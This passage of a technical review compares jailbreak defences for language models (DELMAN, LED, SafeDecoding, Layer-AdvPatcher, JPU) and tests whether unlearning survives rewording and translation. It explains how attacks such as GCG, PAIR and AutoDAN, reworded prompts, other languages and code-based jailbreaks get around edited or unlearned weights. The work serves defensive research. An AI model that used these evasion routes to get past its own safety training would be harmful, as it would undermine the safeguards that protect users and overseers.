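2. GPT-4 writes five sentences of 15 to 30 words that each use this word once.
3. DELMAN runs the sentences through the model and averages the word's keys (the layer's activation coefficients).
4. With the weights frozen, it searches for a replacement output for layer 8 at the word's position. The replacement should make the model answer the harmful question with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that."
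5. It changes the output weights of layers 7 and 8 so that the averaged key produces the replacement output, using MEMIT's closed-form solution.

Step 4 specifies the replacement output, which SafeLLM leaves open. Every harmful word leads to the same refusal, and this uniformity seems to help. In *EVA*, which extends DELMAN to models that read images as well, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared the fixed refusal with refusals tailored to each question. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the fixed refusal reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 54.5% to 0.8%, while tailored refusals reduced it only to 21.3%. Wang, Qiu and colleagues suggest that an edit to a few layers can't easily teach a model many different sentences.

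Acting on the prompt has an advantage against attacks like GCG, which add text after the question. Attention only brings in information from earlier positions, so the added text can't change the key of an earlier word. The edited layers still produce the same output at that word, although the added text may affect how the model uses that output later.

### Protecting harmless uses

A model that refuses whenever it sees "bomb" can't answer a history question. DELMAN tries to prevent this by adding a penalty when it searches for the replacement output $v$:

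$$v^* = \arg\min_v \left[-\log p_v(r \mid x) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_v(\cdot \mid u)\,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid u)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the harmful question, $r$ is the refusal, and $u$ is the harmless question "What is [word]?". The subscript $v$ marks the model with the replacement output in place. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The first term makes the refusal likely, and the second keeps the answer to $u$ close to the original.

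The same $v$ has to work for both questions, so whether the model refuses depends on how the layers after the edited one combine $v$ with the rest of the prompt. The keys don't separate harmful from harmless uses of the word either. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid harmful content in the five sentences, so the averaged key comes from harmless uses. The edit should therefore also activate strongly on harmless prompts.

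The penalty is also fairly weak, with $\lambda = 0.0625$. Suppose the original model starts its answer to "What is a bomb?" with a refusal 1% of the time, and the replacement output raises this to 90%. If we count only two possible openings, refusal or answer, the KL divergence is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.8$$

Multiplied by $\lambda$, this adds about 0.24 to the loss. The loss would rise by the same amount if the probability of refusing the harmful question fell from 1 to 0.79. The search could therefore lower the loss by making refusal of the harmful question more reliable, even if the model then often refused the harmless one.

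Even a stronger penalty would directly protect only questions that ask for a definition. Preserving the definition of a bomb may help with similar questions, but it doesn't ensure that the model will explain how bomb-disposal teams work or summarise a novel about a bombing. The template suits verbs even less. "What is hack?" is an odd question, and a model that answers it well may still refuse to help someone hack together a bookshelf.

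XSTest would be a natural way to measure false refusals, but Wang and colleagues don't report a false refusal rate. In EVA, Wang and colleagues compared KL divergence with two other penalties on Vicuna and found little difference in safety (6.8% to 7.3%). They didn't include a version without a penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty helps.

### Results on jailbreaks and ordinary tasks

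Wang and colleagues edited Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat using 200 questions from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They tested the models on those questions and on 100 from each of the AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct collections. They attacked the models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers.

The table shows average attack success rates and MT-Bench scores, which rate conversations out of 10. The LoRA row gives results for refusal training on the same 200 questions. SafeDecoding changes token probabilities during generation, and LED fine-tunes whole layers.

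| Defence | Vicuna, attack success | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Llama-2, attack success | Llama-2, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 82.1% | 6.77 | 23.2% | 6.89 |
| LoRA | 23.2% | 5.64 | 8.6% | 6.90 |
| SafeDecoding | 10.7% | 6.61 | 1.2% | 6.17 |
| LED | 8.8% | 3.70 | 2.6% | 5.80 |
| DELMAN | 6.7% | 6.84 | 0.1% | 6.31 |

DELMAN has the lowest attack success rate on both models. Vicuna's small gain on MT-Bench is probably noise, but Llama-2 loses more than half a point. Llama-2 was easier to protect, since it was already fairly safe and its prompts included Meta's standard safety instructions.

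The protection carries over to new questions. On Vicuna, DELMAN's average is 8.3% on the HarmBench questions used for the edit and 6.2% on the other three collections. But questions from different collections can share words such as "bomb", and Wang and colleagues don't report how many test questions contained an edited word.

Models edited with DELMAN mostly score close to the originals on seven other tasks. The largest drop on Vicuna is in recognising names, from 0.287 to 0.254. The scores on one of the seven tasks, the school maths problems in GSM8K, are hard to interpret because both unedited models get about 98%. Models of this size and age normally solve far fewer, so the test may have measured something easier than solving the problems.

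### How much does the choice of word matter?

The most informative control used the third-to-last word of each question in place of the harmful word. Wang and colleagues call these words "clean" tokens, though some may be relevant to the harm, such as "build" in "build a bomb". The table shows GCG's success rate on Llama-2.

| Edited words | HarmBench | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MT-Bench |
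|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 39% | 46% | 45% | 6.89 |
| Harmful | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 6.31 |
| Third-to-last | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 5.09 |

Linking ordinary words to a refusal stopped nearly as many attacks but badly damaged normal conversation. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to how often ordinary words appear in harmless prompts. These words also appear in harmful prompts, which would explain the protection. If so, linking harmful words is useful mainly because it triggers fewer unwanted refusals.

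A later comparison in EVA fits this account. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat choose the words instead of GPT-4o, only 54.5% of its choices matched GPT-4o's. GCG's average success rate on the edited Llama-2 rose only from 0.3% to 1.8%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 6.31 to 5.39. When the much larger Qwen2.5-72B chose the words, 92.3% of its choices matched and the MT-Bench score was 6.12.

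Editing words from one category of harm also protected Llama-2 against others. For example, an edit for chemical and biological questions made attacks that asked for misinformation less successful. Wang and colleagues attribute this to similar keys, because the keys of harmful words from different categories overlap in a two-dimensional plot at the edited layer. But the control with ordinary words weakens this explanation, because it shows that an edit can stop attacks without using harmful words' keys. The edits may work partly by making Llama-2 more likely to refuse in general. Measuring how often Llama-2 refuses harmless requests after each single-category edit would help distinguish these explanations.

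DELMAN can also add protection in stages. In tests on Llama-2, four successive edits for different categories kept reducing GCG's success rate, and later edits didn't undo earlier ones. In two sequences, the final average success rates over the four collections were 3.3% and 3.8%, compared with 0.3% when DELMAN made all the edits at once. The MT-Bench scores were slightly higher, at 6.35 and 6.64. Four rounds are too few to show whether DELMAN avoids the damage that many successive MEMIT or ROME edits can cause, and Wang and colleagues say longer sequences need more study.

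### Prompts that avoid the edited word

PAIR rewrites the prompt, so it could replace the edited word. On Vicuna, its attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time against DELMAN, the same average as GCG, and 5.0% of the time against LED. But these prompts are a limited test of rewording, because PAIR generated them for the unedited model and its rewriting was not aimed at avoiding any particular word.

In EVA, Wang and colleagues repeated all three attacks against the edited models, a harder test that SafeLLM lacks. The table shows average attack success rates for the text-only version of EVA, whose results on Vicuna and Llama-2 are the same as DELMAN's.

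| Model | Unedited | Edited, original attacks | Edited, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% |

Most of the protection remains, although attacks on Qwen2.5 become about nine times as successful. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate rises more (from 7.8% to 15.5%) than PAIR's (from 7.8% to 10.8%). If avoiding the edited word were an easy way around the defence, we might expect PAIR to gain the most, but the results don't show how often PAIR removed the word.

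EVA assumes that every disguised attack still refers to the harmful concept, "implicitly or explicitly", and that the model represents the concept in much the same way each time. This is plausible for an explicit reference, but an implicit one may contain none of the edited words, and then the edit works only if its words have keys similar to those of the edited words. Neither paper tests this by removing the edited word from every prompt. Such a test should also measure that similarity, because a refusal could come from the model's original safety training rather than the edit.

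### LED: fine-tuning whole layers

LED (May 2024) also changes selected layers to make a model refuse, but it doesn't select words in the prompt. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues first removed groups of consecutive layers to see when a model began answering harmful questions. They call the layers that mattered safety layers, and these were mostly early ones. They then converted the residual stream into token probabilities after each layer, and found that several of the last layers favoured the harmful answer during a jailbreak. LED fine-tunes the safety layers and a few middle layers so that those late layers favour a refusal instead.

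On Mistral-7B, this reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 97% to 11.3%. The choice of layer mattered, but the name "safety layers" may be misleading, since changing a middle layer worked nearly as well as changing an early one. Fine-tuning layer 4 alone reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 100% to 17.7%, and fine-tuning layer 13, a middle layer, reduced it to 24.8%. Fine-tuning layer 26 reduced it only to 78.8%. Fine-tuning only early layers gave the strongest protection but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 6.64, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to oversensitivity to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Including middle layers kept the score at 7.08.

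The DELMAN comparison may make LED look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues said that LED had no official code and wrote their own version, although LED's published abstract links to code. In their tests, LED lowered Llama-2's MT-Bench score by 1.09 points, compared with 0.07 in LED's own paper, even though both teams fine-tuned the same six layers. About two thirds of DELMAN's average safety lead on Vicuna also comes from a single test, GCG attacks on JailbreakBench, where 34% of attacks succeeded against LED and 17% against DELMAN.

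DELMAN is much faster, however. EVA reports 0.4 hours on one GPU for the text-only edit of Vicuna and 6.2 hours for LED.

### Words in the prompt or words in the answer

DELMAN can help when harmful instructions in the output contain no obvious word for SafeLLM to suppress. The prompt often names the harmful goal, and DELMAN can link that name to a refusal before the model writes anything. However, an attacker can reword the prompt to avoid the linked words. SafeLLM acts on words in the model's output, so its edit could still work on a new prompt that leads to the same harmful word, provided the layer's key is similar enough.

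The two approaches can overlap. As a model generates an answer, the words it has already written become part of its input, so DELMAN's edit could also take effect when one of the targeted words appears in the answer. Wang and colleagues don't test this.

Li and colleagues call SafeLLM "the first token-level unlearning defense against jailbreak attacks" but don't cite DELMAN or LED. DELMAN had already appeared in February 2025 and at a major conference in July, and its conclusion describes it as a "token-level editing method". SafeLLM was therefore not the first defence to trace a harmful word into the feed-forward layers and edit their weights, so its claim to be first depends on the word "unlearning". DELMAN teaches the model to refuse and isn't presented as making it forget, while SafeLLM is meant to remove the harmful answer. But the evidence for SafeLLM shows suppression, not lost knowledge,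 so the two methods differ more clearly in which words they edit.

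## Layer-AdvPatcher and JPU: acting on the word "Sure"

Many harmful answers open with a word of agreement, such as "Sure". Layer-AdvPatcher and JPU use these opening words, rather than the harmful words that follow, to decide which weights to change. Layer-AdvPatcher made Mistral-7B's answers less harmful, but the model also refused less often. JPU reduced the success rate of a broad mix of jailbreaks on Llama-2 from 21.15% to 4.44%, though it trained on prompts similar to those in the test and helped Llama-3 much less. The JPU paper also suggests that different jailbreaks reach a harmful answer through different weights, which would be a problem for any edit fixed in advance.

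### Why target "Sure"?

Harmful words differ from one request to the next, so a defence like SafeLLM may need hundreds of edits. But a word of agreement such as "Sure" can open an answer on any topic, and it comes before the harmful content. If the model starts with a refusal instead, it usually keeps refusing.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, showed how much the opening matters. When they attacked Vicuna-7B with GCG, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token, but words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", were still among the top candidates. Their defence makes those words more probable without editing the model. It trains a copy of the model to refuse harmful requests, then combines the original's probabilities $p$ with the copy's probabilities $p'$:

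$$P(w) \propto p(w) + \alpha\,[\,p'(w) - p(w)\,]$$

Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.8 in the original model and 0.6 in the copy, while "Sorry" has 0.1 and 0.3. The formula gives 0.2 for "Sure" and 0.7 for "Sorry", so the answer starts with a refusal even though "Sure" was more likely than "Sorry" in both models. They used the formula only for the first two tokens of each answer. On Vicuna, the method reduced GCG's success rate from 100% to 4% and AutoDAN's from 88% to 0%.

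The drawback is that the opening word isn't what makes an answer harmful. In 31 of 250 answers with SafeDecoding, the model first refused and then complied. Lyu and colleagues argue more generally that safety training can fail in the middle of an answer as well as at the start. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead used a staged version of DPO to suppress unsafe tokens throughout the answer. Between positions 20 and 100, it suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO did, and the models better withstood attacks that bypass the opening.

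### How Layer-AdvPatcher chooses its layers

Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, introduced Layer-AdvPatcher in January 2025. It gives each layer $\ell$ a "toxic score", which is the total probability of agreeing words after that layer, averaged over $N$ harmful prompts:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T} p_\ell(t \mid x_j)$$

Here $T$ is a hand-picked list of words such as "sure", "absolutely" and "yes". To get $p_\ell$, the method converts the residual stream after layer $\ell$ into token probabilities, as LED does. If "sure" and "yes" have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 on one prompt and 0.10 and 0.05 on another, the layer's score is 0.20.

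The team used 100 prompts from AdvBench. An earlier draft of *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* reports the highest scores near layer 30 in Mistral-7B and layer 31 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which fits the layers the method edits (29–30 and 30–31, respectively). The caption in the final version gives layer 28 and layers 21 to 24 instead, so it is unclear how well the edited layers match the peaks.

The score also doesn't reliably show where the agreement comes from because earlier layers may have promoted the word, as with TULIP's choice of layers. Almost any word a model is about to write becomes more probable in the last layers. A better score would measure how much each layer promotes "Sure" and compare harmful prompts with harmless ones that also get "Sure" as a reply.

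### Self-generated data and a three-part loss

Layer-AdvPatcher creates its own forget set. The team trains the highest-scoring layer in a copy of the model to give harmful answers, then collects the copy's answers to AdvBench prompts with about 10% of the tokens removed at random. This should produce more varied harmful answers than a fixed dataset. The original model then trains on the loss

$$L = \sum \log p(h \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \sum \log p(u \mid x) \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid d)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid d)\big)$$

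where $h$ is a harmful answer to the prompt $x$, $u$ is unrelated harmless text, $d$ is ordinary text and $p_0$ is the model before the edit. The first term is gradient ascent on the harmful answer. The second makes the unrelated text a more likely reply, and the third keeps predictions on ordinary text close to the original.

These terms closely follow Yao and colleagues' unlearning method. The main differences are the self-generated data and the restriction to two late layers. The agreeing words affect only the choice of layers, because the loss covers every token of the answer. In Mistral, the edit changes two of the attention matrices and a normalisation step in each edited layer, but not the feed-forward weights.

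### Less harmful answers but fewer refusals

The table shows results before and after the edit. A judge model rates harm from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). HEx-PHI is another collection of harmful requests, and DeepInception is a handwritten jailbreak.

| Test | Mistral, harm score | Mistral, attack success | Llama-2, harm score | Llama-2, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, no jailbreak | 3.14 → 2.43 | 5.8% → 7.7% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
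| HEx-PHI, no jailbreak | 3.00 → 2.59 | 17.2% → 23.8% | 1.18 → 1.17 | 0.7% → 1.4% |
| GCG | 3.88 → 3.22 | 41.3% → 58.7% | 2.00 → 1.82 | 14.4% → 13.5% |
| PAIR | 4.42 → 3.65 | 62.5% → 75.0% | 1.95 → 1.75 | 38.6% → 34.1% |
| DeepInception | 4.22 → 4.26 | 100% → 98% | 3.10 → 3.26 | 62% → 70% |

Layer-AdvPatcher lowers the harm score in seven of the ten comparisons, but it lowers the attack success rate in only three and raises it in six. According to the abstract, it reduces both. For Mistral under GCG, the harm score fell while the attack success rate rose. The two success rates correspond to 43 and 61 answers out of 104, so the rise is unlikely to be chance.

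Both results can be true because the attack success rate and the harm score measure different things. Ouyang and colleagues appear to use the same two measures as Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues' attack success rate, like the one in the CKU tests, counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. An off-topic answer can therefore raise the rate even if the judge model gives it a harm score of 1.

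Suppose a model gives ten answers, of which four are extremely harmful and six are refusals. The attack success rate is 40% and the average harm score is 2.6. After an edit, two answers are harmful, four are off-topic and four are refusals. The success rate rises to 60%, but the harm score falls to 1.8.

Layer-AdvPatcher's loss could easily have this effect, because it rewards unrelated replies and penalises harmful ones. The draft calls the unrelated text meaningless, though its diagram shows a refusal as an example. However, Mistral's score of 3.22 under GCG is above the middle of the scale, so the edited model still gave many harmful answers.

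The attack success rate is especially misleading for the unedited Mistral on AdvBench. Only 5.8% of its answers lacked a refusal phrase, yet the average harm score was 3.14. Even if those answers all scored 5, the rest must have averaged about 3.0. The model evidently gave harmful answers that also contained a refusal phrase, and the success rate missed nearly all of them.

SafeDecoding protected Llama-2 better than Layer-AdvPatcher against all three jailbreaks. Asking the model to check its own answers gave harm scores at least as low as Layer-AdvPatcher's in every test. But on Llama-2, those checks reduced the average quality of ordinary answers from 4.44 to 1.69 out of 5, while Layer-AdvPatcher left quality about the same or slightly better on both models.

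Ouyang and colleagues also found that changing all of a layer's parameters during unlearning led to higher attack success rates than changing only some attention parameters. They conclude that a more complete edit makes the model more vulnerable. But the more complete edit might instead have made the model produce more nonsense, which would also raise the measured success rate.

### Jailbreaks that avoid the unlearned weights

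Wang, Jian and colleagues (not the team behind DELMAN) developed Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU). They first examined why some jailbreaks still worked on a Llama-2 model treated with Eraser, which unlearns whole harmful answers.

They used an importance score like CKU's to find the parameters that mattered most for plain harmful questions, and treated these as the region that Eraser had erased. In the middle layers, successful jailbreaks depended mostly on other parameters. The team then traced how influence flowed through the feed-forward layers and found that the jailbreaks' paths increasingly overlapped with the path of a plain harmful question towards the end of the model. The jailbreaks therefore seem to bypass the unlearned parameters and rejoin the usual path to a harmful answer later.

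The overlap between two paths is the number of neurons they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, if two paths of 100 neurons share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. Across the layers that mattered most, the overlap was lower after training with JPU than in the Eraser model.

The explanation is plausible, but the low overlap in the middle layers is not strong evidence for it. Jailbreaks can look very different from plain questions, for example by wrapping the request in code, so the model might use different parameters for them in those layers even without unlearning. Running the same comparison on the original Llama-2, or on harmless questions rewritten in the same ways, would help distinguish the two explanations. The team also identified the erased region by its importance for harmful questions, and that region may not match the weights that Eraser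 changed most.

*HARC* (2026) offers some independent support. It measured two directions in a model's internal vectors, one for recognising harm and one for refusing. While the model read the prompt, a role-play jailbreak suppressed only the refusal signal, PAIR suppressed only the harm signal, and a code-based jailbreak suppressed both. Once the model was writing its answer, its vectors under the role-play and PAIR jailbreaks resembled those of ordinary harmful answers, but its vectors under the code-based jailbreak remained separate.

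### Tracing back from "Sure"

JPU repeats four steps during training:

1. It samples from a pool of about 200 jailbreak prompts of several kinds, keeps those that the current model does not reliably refuse, and creates variations of them.
2. It traces the feed-forward connections that contribute most to the logit of "Sure" on these prompts.
3. It subtracts each connection's contribution on harmless tasks and selects the 0.05% with the highest remaining scores, or one connection in 2,000.
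4. It trains the selected connections to make refusals more likely, and trains the whole model to preserve its performance on harmless tasks.

For each prompt, JPU calculates the loss on a fixed refusal and keeps the prompt if the loss is above 0.5. This corresponds to a probability below about 0.61, either for the whole refusal or for a typical token, depending on how JPU calculates the loss. A high loss doesn't prove that a jailbreak works, since the model might refuse in other words.

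The tracing step gives each connection a flow score:

$$F = |W| \times \left|A\,\frac{\partial z_{\text{Sure}}}{\partial A}\right|$$

$W$ is the connection's weight, $A$ is the activation and $z_{\text{Sure}}$ is the logit of "Sure". The second factor estimates how much that logit would change if the activation became zero. With a weight of 0.5, an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3, the score is 0.30. If the same connection scores 0.25 on harmless tasks, its final score is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. A connection that scores 0.20 on jailbreaks and 0.01 on harmless tasks would rank higher, with a final score of 0.19.

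Because the formula uses absolute values, a derivative of −0.3 gives the same score as 0.3. JPU can therefore select connections that make "Sure" less likely as well as those that make it more likely. Deleting connections that make "Sure" less likely could make the model less safe, but JPU retrains the connections it selects instead of deleting them. Deletion can also have unpredictable effects elsewhere in the network. In a case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), disabling neurons across all layers that seemed to promote harm lowered the model's safety score, apparently because some of them influenced useful neurons in later layers.

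The weights $\theta$ then change according to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[\,M \odot \nabla(L_h + \beta L_s) + \lambda \nabla L_u\,\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $M$ is 1 for selected connections and 0 for the rest. $L_h$ is the refusal loss, and $L_s$ is the distance between the model's internal vectors and the average vector for a set of safe examples. $L_u$ is the loss on harmless tasks. The mask $M$ doesn't apply to $L_u$, so JPU can change any weight in the model, not just the selected 0.05%.

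JPU is a form of refusal training that uses the agreeing word "Sure" to choose where most of its safety updates go. Despite its name, it has no term that lowers the probability of harmful answers, or even of "Sure".

### Results on mixed jailbreaks

The main test uses 70,000 mixed jailbreak prompts based on 50 AdvBench questions. The team also used these prompts to compare Eraser, Safe Unlearning and CKU. The table also shows false refusal rates on XSTest. RSFT fine-tunes the model against successive rounds of attack prompts, and Circuit Breaker training redirects the model's internal vectors when it starts to produce harmful content.

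| Training | Llama-2, attack success | Llama-2, false refusals | Llama-3, attack success | Llama-3, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 21.15% | 28.8% | 16.43% | 3.2% |
| RSFT | 15.20% | 36.4% | 15.10% | 6.0% |
| Eraser | 14.76% | 33.3% | 15.90% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45% | 27.8% | 15.65% | 5.4% |
| Circuit Breaker | 11.15% | 29.8% | 14.80% | 5.6% |
| CKU | 8.15% | 25.6% | 14.10% | 5.1% |
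| JPU | 4.44% | 22.4% | 12.20% | 1.6% |

JPU has the lowest rate in every column. It removed about four fifths of the successful attacks on Llama-2 but only a quarter of those on Llama-3. Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. For example, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.31 to 6.24 on Llama-2 and from 8.10 to 7.98 on Llama-3.

The drop in false refusals is unusual for a defence that trains a model to refuse. The harmless-task loss may explain it, since it trains the whole model to keep giving useful answers. The comparison with the other defences is less certain, because the team may have measured their rates differently. The rates for JPU and the original models match whole numbers of refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (8 and 4 for Llama-3, for instance), but most of the other defences' rates don't.

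The attack success rates probably favour JPU too. JPU trains on prompts from five of the six jailbreak methods in the test, and its training and test prompts use the same 50 questions. Both sets consist of full jailbreak prompts, although the published paper denies any overlap on the grounds that the tests use full jailbreaks and not bare questions. Eraser, Safe Unlearning and CKU don't train on jailbreaks. The judge also looks for refusal phrases, which JPU trains the model to use.

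JPU also did well on most of the other tests, which use AIM, GCG, AutoDAN and varied token sampling. With varied sampling, for example, JPU cut the attack success rate on Llama-2 from 19% to 1%. The exception was AutoDAN on Llama-3 with Eraser's 417 reworded questions, where JPU's rate was 11.15%, compared with 10.79% for Safe Unlearning and 9.83% for CKU. The gap between JPU and CKU is only about five answers.

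### Do the traced connections matter?

Wang and colleagues tested versions of JPU with one part changed or removed, using the mixed jailbreaks on Llama-2.

| Version | Attack success rate | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 20.0% | 56.4 |
| Connections chosen by importance score | 7.7% | 57.0 |
| Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | 7.9% | 57.6 |
| No harmless-task loss | 5.1% | 56.0 |
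| No term for safe internal vectors | 4.9% | 57.0 |
| Full JPU | 4.4% | 57.6 |

Training random connections achieved almost nothing, so the choice of connections matters here. In CKU's similar control, random neurons did nearly as well as chosen ones. The difference may come from the size of the selection. CKU trained 20% of the neurons in each of five layers, and a random set that large includes many that affect the answer, while a random selection of one connection in 2,000 probably includes very few.

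The control therefore shows that JPU needs influential connections, but not that it has to find them by tracing back from "Sure". Choosing connections by a general importance score already reduced the rate to 7.7%, and tracing accounts for at most about three points of further reduction. Tracing from a different word, such as a common opening for harmless answers, would test whether the choice of "Sure" matters.

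The team also restricted JPU to different groups of layers. The averages give more weight to methods with more prompts.

| Layers trained | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | Jailbroken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10.5% | 36.7% | 4.2% | 23.1% |
| 11–20 | 1.2% | 24.9% | 16.0% | 13.1% |
| Last four | 3.6% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Middle to last (full JPU) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 3.2% | 6.5% |

Training only the last four layers gave the best average of the three restricted versions, which fits the idea that the paths converge late. But no restricted version was best against all three jailbreak methods. Training only the early layers worked worst against ReNeLLM and GPTFuzzer but nearly matched full JPU against Jailbroken, the only one of the three not used in JPU's training. Layers selected using one kind of jailbreak could therefore be a poor choice for defending against another.

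### Edits fixed in advance

SafeLLM and DELMAN calculate their edits once from a given set of words and prompts, so they might not stop any jailbreaks that can go around the edited weights. JPU tries to avoid this by looking for new jailbreak routes after each round of training.

Adapting the prompts to the current model helped, but a fixed set achieved about four fifths of the full improvement, reducing the attack success rate from 21.15% to 7.9%. Training can also protect against unfamiliar jailbreaks, though how much varies greatly. When JPU trained only on code-based jailbreaks, GPTFuzzer's success rate fell from 16.4% to 0.6%, but the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated search for jailbreak strategies, fell only from 63.7% to 30.0%. Adding prompts from two other families, including some from AutoDAN-Turbo itself, reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's rate to 12.7%.

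Wang and colleagues didn't test SafeLLM, so none of this shows that it fails in the same way. They diagnosed only Eraser, which doesn't choose particular feed-forward layers to edit. SafeLLM may even have an advantage because it acts on the answer. Two of the three jailbreaks in *HARC* looked different while the model read the prompt but similar once it was answering. Researchers could test this by comparing the edited layer's keys at the same harmful word under different jailbreaks and checking whether SafeLLM works less well where the keys differ.

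## Unlearned models under rewording and further training

Most unlearning methods suppress a fact well on the questions used in training, but the fact often returns when someone rewords the question or trains the model further. The main exception is JensUn, whose forgetting largely survived both in its developers' own tests. None of these studies tested SafeLLM or DELMAN, and nearly all of them concern facts, not harmful instructions. They are still relevant to SafeLLM's claim of irreversible forgetting, because Li and colleagues reworded only the questions, kept the jailbreaks fixed and reported no further training.

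### The closest tests to SafeLLM's edit

The nearest evidence concerns ROME and MEMIT, the fact editors closest to SafeLLM's formula. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Patil and colleagues deleted facts with both editors and found that the facts could still be recovered from the models' internal vectors and by rephrasing questions.

ROME held up better on reworded questions in *Editing as Unlearning*, as did MEMIT in Meng and colleagues' tests. But MEMIT's success rate was 88.6%, so it still failed on about one paraphrase in nine. If these failures were independent, someone who tried ten paraphrases would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one that gets past the edit. The failures probably tend to occur together, which would make the chance lower.

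All these edits also had an easier target than SafeLLM's, because a fact has a subject and usually a short answer, while a harmful word can appear in many different answers.

### Other languages, scripts and phrasings

The broadest test of rewording, in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), covers 174 combinations of language and script. The researchers used three multilingual models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They taught each model facts in one language, including facts about TOFU's invented authors, then made it unlearn some of them in that language and asked about them in others.

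They tested three methods: RMU, SimNPO and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. To compare the methods fairly, they stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of what the model had learned in the training language. They measured what remained by

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length. $p_{FT}$ comes from the model before unlearning, $p_U$ from the unlearned model, and $p_O$ from a model that never saw the facts. If these are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, then $R$ is 0.25, so unlearning has removed 75% of the gain. The table shows the percentage removed.

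| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Amount left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

Translating only the question made little difference. When the answer also had to be in another language, more than a third of the gain remained after RMU. Gradient difference removed more of it, but at 110.5% it left the model performing worse than one that had never seen the answers. SafeLLM may be more vulnerable to translation than these methods, because a translated answer might contain none of the tokens it suppressed.

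Changing the script can have a similar effect. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in the Roman alphabet. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 on the Romanised question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 on the same question in Hindi's usual script.

Skow and colleagues also ranked types of English paraphrase, but only after unlearning with SimNPO. For each pair of types, they counted how often one gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other on the same question. The table shows each type's average win rate.

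| What changes in the question | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb, such as "can" or "might" | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Main and subordinate clauses | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Sentence type, such as question to command | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| A word, for a common synonym | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| A word, for a synonym that fits the context | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| Arrangement of clauses or sentences | 37.3% | 44.2% |
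| One word for several, or the reverse | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Active or passive voice | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| Word order | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Modal-verb paraphrases had the highest win rate in all three models after unlearning, but they also had the highest beforehand, so they may simply be the easiest questions to answer. The change in win rate is a better measure of the effect of unlearning. It rose by 4 to 7 points for all five types that rearrange the sentence and fell for both kinds of synonym. This suggests that SimNPO's suppression depends partly on sentence structure and carries over better when only a word changes.

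The evidence for this is modest. Each comparison uses 12 to 92 questions, and a win rate shows which wording causes more leakage but not the amount.

Unlearning in more languages leaves fewer answers exposed but produces more gibberish. In models that had learned the facts in six languages, English-only unlearning left 55.3% of the answers fully exposed. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 13.7%, but the share of gibberish answers rose from 3.1% to 16.9%. Skow and colleagues therefore developed a way to choose a few languages from which unlearning carries over to the others. On new sets of facts, it left 8% to 27% less residual knowledge in the other languages than an average choice did.

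### Different questions about one claim

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) set a harder test than paraphrasing by asking different kinds of questions about the same claim. They took 438 claims from 245 papers in computer science and medicine, including retracted papers. For each claim, they wrote multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason questions, kept those the model could answer reliably, and split them into two sets. They then applied unlearning to one set and tested the model on both.

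The methods were gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, with the last two tested both with and without a retain term. The models were OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives four of the results as the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning. In the table, NPO includes the retain term.

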